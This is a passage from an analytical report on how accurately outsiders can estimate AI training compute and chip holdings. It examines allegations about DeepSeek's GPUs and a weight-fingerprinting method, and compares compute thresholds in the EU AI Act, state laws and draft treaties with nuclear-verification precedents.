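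DeepSeek's silence about H100s doesn't count as evidence in the same way, because disclosing them would have meant admitting to a probable export violation. In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. The official gave no number. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia knows where it shipped its chips but not where resellers sent them, and it had a commercial interest in the answer.

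Two months earlier, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had said in a report that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of restricted chips. The committee relied on SemiAnalysis for the numbers, so its report is not independent evidence for the estimate.

### Reports of smuggled Blackwells

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) puts the number at 2,000 to 2,300 B100s and B200s. Supposedly, "phantom" data centers in Southeast Asia ordered the chips legally, and smugglers then took the equipment apart and shipped it to China under false descriptions.

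If these chips were all B200s, they would provide about 4,600 to 5,300 H100e. That is a small part of any national estimate of smuggling, but it would have roughly doubled the computing power that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had disclosed.

Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of phantom data centers and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", though it would follow up any tip. But chip smuggling in general was plausible, since US prosecutors had just broken up a scheme involving more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, as PhoneArena notes. DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training its next model on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. PhoneArena only paraphrases the denial, so its exact scope is unclear.

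On 23 February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official thought the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official didn't give a number of chips and wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

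DeepSeek released its V4 model in April. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two versions. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4-Flash uses 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. DeepSeek tested one piece of software, which overlaps calculation with communication between chips, on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. But as Chris McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the report doesn't identify the chips used to train the model, although the V3 report did.

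This silence is suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. The published numbers don't settle whether DeepSeek used Blackwells either. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7e24 FLOP, about three times as much as V3's. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, that would take 161 days on 2,048 H800s, or 33 days on 10,000. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V4-Pro without any Blackwells, though it would have taken a long time if it had only the H800s it had disclosed.

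McGuire also cites DeepSeek's admission that it lacked the chips to offer V4-Pro to most customers. This fits a fleet of a few thousand modern chips better than one of 50,000, but it doesn't rule out the larger one. V4-Pro is a large model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and demand for a leading free model can exceed what even a large fleet can serve.

### Traces in the weights

The first technical evidence came in November 2026 from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher. In his Unemployment Labs report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, he looks for traces of the random numbers a model starts with.

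Before training, software fills a model's parameters with values from a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. A GPU divides this work among parallel workers, whose number depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 workers, one fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The same sequence therefore ends up in different parameter positions on different chips.

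Training changes most of these values but leaves some intact, such as those in the parameters for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts for ones that reproduced the unchanged values.

*В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that tests on real hardware found DeepSeek had used the same seed for V3 and V4-Flash but different chips. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values checked in V3, and a B300 could not. For V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of parameters exactly and another 16 closely, while the H100 failed. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

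These results are very hard to explain by chance. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best accidental match in such a large search should be about 8 standard deviations from random, but the strongest match for each of the Blackwell models was at least 49. Certain AMD chips can mimic the Blackwell layout with about half their cores switched off. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for V4-Pro.

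Independent checks are still limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports DePue's claim that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he didn't name, had confirmed the results. As of mid-November, his public code lacked the V4-Pro data, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

For V3, the method confirms the chip generation but not which chip DeepSeek used, because the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same traces. It therefore can't distinguish legal H800s from smuggled H100s. The engineering is better evidence on that point. As Heise notes, DeepSeek set aside part of each GPU to manage data traffic between chips, which makes the most sense on a chip with slowed-down connections, like the H800.

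For V4, the traces identify only the chip that created the starting values. A developer could create those values on one machine and train on others, though it would have little reason to. V4-Flash's traces match the B200 or B300, in line with The Information's report, but V4-Pro's match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72. If DeepSeek trained each version on the same type of chip that created its starting values, the shipment described in December can't account for all the hardware it used.

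The traces don't show where the chips were or who owned them. DeepSeek might have rented them in Malaysia, for example. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports Tom's Hardware's view that Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells abroad at the time. Rented chips wouldn't belong in a count of the chips DeepSeek owns.

DePue also estimated how many chips each run needed by dividing its FLOP by the amount one chip could do at 35% utilization during the run, which he took to be two to three months for V4-Pro. His report gives 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for V4-Pro, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The Russian article, published a day later, gives 3,000, so he seems to have revised the estimate. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, which actually used 2,048, but the length of that run was known. For V4, he had to assume the length,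 and doubling it would halve the number of chips. The Vanguard reports that DePue isn't confident in these counts.

### Which claims have held up?

The 10,000 A100s and the 2,048 H800s are the best-supported figures. DeepSeek has mentioned both kinds of chip in later papers, and V3's weights confirm that it used Hopper chips. The peak of 2,224 H800s in the March 2025 disclosure probably includes the chips that trained V3, so the two H800 figures shouldn't be added. The 2,224 H800s and the 10,000 A100s together equal about 5,400 H100e, a fifth of SemiAnalysis' total. This is a minimum, because DeepSeek had no obligation to disclose all its chips.

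Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s was probably a version of SemiAnalysis' estimate, in which case it is wrong, and no other evidence for it has appeared. DeepSeek's reported denial about Blackwells also looks doubtful, though it could be technically true if DeepSeek only created V4's starting values on Blackwells, or if the denial referred only to smuggled chips and DeepSeek rented its Blackwells.

The allegation that DeepSeek used Blackwells for V4 has gained real support, but the claim that the chips were smuggled to Inner Mongolia still depends on unnamed sources. The US government has made no evidence for it public, and no prosecutor is known to have charged anyone with supplying the chips.

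No one has properly tested SemiAnalysis' estimate. The March 2025 disclosure counts against the 10,000 H800s and the 30,000 H20s, and High-Flyer's likely income counts against the $1.6 billion, but neither is conclusive. The 10,000 H100s are the hardest to check, because DeepSeek would not admit to having them, Nvidia would not have sold them directly, and a model's weights would not show whether it was trained on H100s or H800s.

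## Are the error margins small enough for treaty thresholds?

Outside estimates are good enough to detect a training run or chip cluster far above a limit, but not to prove that a developer near the limit has exceeded it. For example, the rule of 6 puts the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 9.7e24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold for the European Union's strictest rules on general-purpose models. This estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic and all of the reinforcement learning, so the true total is probably above the threshold, but DeepSeek's published figures aren't enough to confirm that.

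### Limits in law and in draft treaties

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP could pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service). The threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act is 1e26 FLOP. None of these laws bans training above its threshold.

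Some treaty proposals would limit the computing power used for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted an agreement to be led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its *Summary* (2026) gives the same limits as the original draft. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses much higher limits in an example of how a ban could work.

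| Law or proposal | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP | extra duties for the developer |
| California and New York laws | 1e26 FLOP | safety and disclosure duties |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1e27 FLOP for training | banned |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1e20 FLOP per second for running a model | banned |
| Scher and colleagues | 1e22 FLOP for training | inspectors must approve the run |
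| Scher and colleagues | 1e23 FLOP for further training of an existing model | banned |
| Scher and colleagues | 1e24 FLOP for training | banned |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100e in one cluster | chips must move to a monitored site |

The limits in the two proposed training bans differ by a factor of 1,000, far more than the error in most estimates. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5e26 FLOP, is half of Aguirre's limit and 500 times MIRI's. Scher and colleagues set MIRI's limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by about a factor of 3 each year. By their count, 50 to 100 models had already passed 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025.

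### What counts toward the total?

Two people with perfect records could still disagree about whether a model is over a limit, because rules differ on which compute to count. In the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away. It doesn't count the compute used to train a larger model from which a smaller one learns, but Aguirre does.

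Suppose a developer uses 5e24 FLOP to train a small model and 6e23 FLOP to generate text for it with a larger model that took 2.7e25 FLOP to train. The small model's total is 5.6e24 FLOP under the Commission's rules and about 3.3e25 FLOP under Aguirre's. The totals differ by a factor of almost 6 and fall on opposite sides of 1e25 FLOP.

MIRI's chip limit has a similar complication, because a cluster also counts if it has more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). An H20 has 96 gigabytes, so 14 of them would exceed the limit while providing only about 2 H100e. An inventory that recorded only H100e would miss such a cluster.

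### The 30% margin in EU guidance

The European Commission lets developers use any method to estimate training compute, as long as the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because developers may have to report before training is complete. Developers must document their method and assumptions, but the standard is their own "best judgement", so they can meet it in good faith and still be off by more than 30%.

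Outsiders use the same two formulas as the Commission, whose worked examples show how easily an estimate can fall outside the allowed margin of error. For one unnamed language model, the Commission multiplies 370,000 H100-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization of 50%, the top of the usual range, to get about 6.5e23 FLOP. If the true utilization was below 35%, the estimate was too high by more than the margin allows.

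Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute within the EU's 30% margin when its developer publishes enough about it. The chip-hours estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was well within that margin, but an estimate for Beam based on a normal guess at its utilization would have fallen outside it, as would a typical estimate from test scores. For most closed models, outsiders can't tell whether their estimates are within the margin.

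Regulators with access to a developer's records would also have trouble proving a false report. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing an estimate based on hardware with one based on the model's parameters and data. The two can differ by a factor of 2 even when the developer reports honestly, so a gap of that size isn't evidence of fraud. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance. For gaps between those two sizes, a regulator would have to ask for more documents.

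The guidelines avoid the problem in one case. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model can take on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate that compute and the original model is in the systemic-risk category, the threshold is a third of 1e25 FLOP. A fixed number is cruder, but the company can check its own compute against it without estimating anyone else's.

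### The reports that outsiders won't see

These laws will probably produce better figures than any outsider has, but few of them will be public. In the EU, developers must record a model's compute, training time, and known or estimated energy use. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can ask for this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections. The list can show which side of a threshold a model is on, but not how far it is from the threshold, and the Commission can also list models for reasons other than compute.

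California's law exempts the incident reports and internal risk assessments that developers send to the state from public-records requests. An earlier federal order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, would have been more useful for checking chip counts, although the reports it required weren't public either. Erben and colleagues say companies had to tell the government about any cluster with a peak speed above 1e20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

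MIRI's draft treaty would give inspectors a developer's training code, data and estimated FLOP, and its chip register would list the type, number and location of chips in every large cluster. The treaty's technical body would share everything it received with the United States and China but would have to protect commercial and state secrets. Outside estimators would therefore have few new figures to check their estimates against, even if governments had excellent ones.

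### Classifying a training run

Suppose that an outsider estimates a run at 5e25 FLOP and the legal limit is 1e26. If the errors follow a log-normal distribution, the true value is as likely to be double the estimate as half of it. The chance that the run was over the limit is:

chance = 1 − Φ(1.645 × ln(limit ÷ estimate) ÷ ln *k*)

Here *k* is the factor by which the 90% interval extends in each direction, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The formula uses 1.645 because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

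The table uses the three factors in Epoch AI's grades and treats the EU's 30% margin as if it were a 90% interval. The last column converts each factor into months of growth, assuming the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold each year.

| Error either way | Chance that a run estimated at 5e25 exceeded 1e26 | Estimate needed for 95% confidence in a breach | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
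| 1.3 | under 0.01% | 1.3e26 | 2 months |
| 3 | 15% | 3e26 | 8 months |
| 10 | 31% | 1e27 | 17 months |
| 31 | 37% | 3.1e27 | 26 months |

An estimate at half the limit is weak reassurance that a model complies. Grok 4's estimated training compute is half of Aguirre's limit of 1e27 FLOP. Even if that estimate had the narrowest error margin Epoch AI uses, there would be about a 15% chance that the true figure was over the limit.

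The last column shows how late an outsider might be in noticing a breach. If a developer's runs grow fivefold each year, they will reach three times the limit about eight months after crossing it. Only then would a typical estimate, with a factor of 3 error, give 95% confidence that the developer is over the limit. Erben and colleagues put the growth at four to five times a year, and at the slower rate the delay is nine and a half months.

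Many models fall in the uncertain range around the EU's threshold. Besides the 33 models on its list, Epoch AI has identified 22 that it believes are below 1e25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out. Of the 25 listed models with a FLOP figure, 14 are at or below 3e25. Some of those estimates are based on published parameters and data, so their errors should be much smaller than a factor of 3, but others are based on test scores or second-hand hardware reports.

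Fewer models are near 1e26 FLOP, but they are harder to classify because most are closed. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5e26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5e25 to 2e26, so it could fall on either side of the 1e26 threshold used by California and New York. Reinforcement learning makes the totals for newer models even less certain.

MIRI's low limit of 1e24 FLOP makes leading models much easier to classify. A run estimated at 1e26 FLOP is 100 times over it. Even if the estimate had the widest of Epoch AI's error margins, a factor of 31, there would be less than a 2% chance that the run was legal. Estimates of Beam's reinforcement learning range from 6.4e23 to 1.3e25 FLOP, but that whole range is above the 1e23 limit that MIRI proposes for post-training. If a treaty's limit were well below the level considered dangerous, even poor estimates could therefore be enough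 to identify large breaches, but the treaty would also ban many models that are probably harmless.

All of this assumes that outsiders know about the model. A developer that trained one in secret would publish no parameter count or test scores, so outsiders would have to look for the chips.

### Looking for hidden chips

The uncertainty about China's chips is large enough to hide many frontier-scale training runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization would perform:

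100,000 × 90 × 86,400 seconds × 9.89e14 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1e26 FLOP

The 90% interval in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100e wide, equal to 13 clusters of 100,000 H100e each. The estimate can't rule out that such clusters exist, but they may not, since many vendors sell smuggled chips in small lots to different buyers.

Better national totals wouldn't be enough to reveal a missing cluster of 100,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that all AI compute inside China is about 1.8 million H100e, so the cluster would be less than 6% of the total. To notice it was missing, an outsider would have to know that total more accurately than anyone knows even Nvidia's worldwide shipments. Epoch AI's double count of Oracle's chips alone equaled ten such clusters.

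The problem is far worse at MIRI's limits, because about 325 H100s are enough to perform 1e24 FLOP in 90 days. That is 0.02% of China's estimated total, and estimates based on revenue, prices and market shares will not be that accurate.

Large individual sites are easier to find. The table shows how much computation clusters of H100s could perform in 90 days at 40% utilization and how much IT power they would need.

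| H100s | IT power | FLOP in 90 days | Highest limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23 kilowatts | 4.9e22 | MIRI's level for inspection |
| 325 | 0.5 megawatts | 1.0e24 | MIRI's ban |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 3.1e24 | MIRI's ban |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 3.1e25 | EU |
| 34,000 | 49 megawatts | 1.0e26 | California and New York |
| 100,000 | 145 megawatts | 3.1e26 | California and New York |

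Training in 8-bit precision could raise the FLOP figures by up to a factor of 2, and newer chips would do the same work with less power.

Scher and colleagues think that satellites can generally pick out sites with more than 10,000 H100e by their size, electrical substations and heat. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious about public images. Its study covers mainly data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centers and lack the usual visible features. If 50 megawatts is the practical lower limit, a site just below it could complete a 1e26 FLOP run in three months. Governments have better satellites than the public, but even they would struggle to spot 325 chips, which use no more power than a medium-sized office building.

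Aguirre's limit on running models would be easier to check from outside than his limit on training. It applies to the speed of the cluster, so an outsider would need to know the number and type of chips but not how long they ran. The first outside count at Colossus 2 was within a few percent of the later filing, although imagery couldn't have shown whether the chips were running one model or many.

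### Can an estimate prove a breach, or only trigger an inspection?

Skeptics argue that the evidence is too imprecise to support an accusation. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2024 assessment by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips at a site, their type or their power use. Heim also co-wrote the study that found that good-faith estimates of the same training run differed by up to a factor of 2. An error could have severe consequences, since MIRI's draft would allow sanctions and, in extreme cases, military strikes against a project to build superintelligence.

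Supporters of outside estimates don't claim that the estimates can prove a breach. The federation's report accepts that satellite images can't show the chips and recommends them as only one of several verification methods. Scher and colleagues give imagery and power data a similar role, with physical inspections to confirm or dismiss a suspicion. Under their draft, a country needs only "credible information" to request an inspection at short notice.

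How much error is acceptable depends on what the estimate is used for. Suppose the limit is 1e26 FLOP and outside estimates have a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way. A strict rule would allow an accusation only if the estimate is at least 3e26 FLOP, while a loose rule would require an inspection if it is at least 5e25 FLOP.

| True compute | Chance of an accusation | Chance of an inspection |
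|---|---|---|
| 3e25 (legal) | under 0.1% | 22% |
| 9e25 (legal) | 4% | 81% |
| 2e26 (illegal) | 27% | 98% |
| 1e27 (illegal) | 96% | over 99.9% |

The strict rule would miss almost three-quarters of developers that used twice the legal amount. The loose rule would catch nearly all of them, but would also trigger inspections of most developers that stayed just below the limit. Many developers might do that, because a legal threshold gives them a reason to stop at 9e25. False alarms are tolerable if inspections are cheap and discreet, but a serious problem if each one leads to sanctions.

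MIRI's draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. If inspectors used all 20 on runs like the one estimated at 5e25, each with a 15% chance of being over the limit, they would expect to find three breaches. They would do better to start with the highest estimates and use other evidence, such as sales records or a whistleblower's report, to choose among the rest.

A bigger weakness of the draft is that its governing council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Public estimates might help, because other countries could examine a satellite image or a permit without anyone revealing an intelligence source. A government that refused an inspection after seeing such evidence would have to explain why, but the evidence could only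 put pressure on it. If inspectors were let in, they would still have to guard against tricks such as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

The case for using estimates as a trigger is therefore strong for large sites and publicly known models, but weak for clusters of a few hundred chips, where outsiders would usually have nothing to estimate from. For those clusters, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on mandatory declarations, sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

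### Warheads and nuclear tests

Outside estimates of nuclear weapons have sometimes been far more accurate than those of AI chips. In early 2009, Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who published regular counts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the US stockpile at about 5,200 warheads. In May 2010, the Defense Department disclosed that the number had been 5,113 at the end of September 2009. The estimate was within 2% of that figure.

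Norris and Kristensen had advantages that chip counters lack. Researchers had followed the same arsenal for decades, and it was shrinking under plans that officials had partly made public. In 2004, for example, the government announced that it would cut the stockpile by almost half, and it later announced that it had done so. By contrast, Colossus 2 quadrupled its power in eight months. One good estimate of the US arsenal is also weak evidence of how well outsiders could count the weapons of a more secretive country.

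Even so, the two superpowers didn't rely on outside counts to enforce their treaties. Under 1991's START I, they exchanged data on the locations of their strategic weapons and, according to Scher and colleagues, carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. An error of 87 warheads is small as a percentage, but 87 is still a large number of weapons to hide.

The closest precedent for a FLOP limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite it as an example of a numerical limit, but it also shows how hard such a limit can be to measure from a distance. American seismologists had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from shock waves, with an uncertainty of about a factor of 2, so a test exactly at the limit could have been measured at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. In the 1980s, the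 Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the data were consistent with compliance. The treaty came into force only in December 1990, after the two countries had agreed to let each other measure large tests on site.
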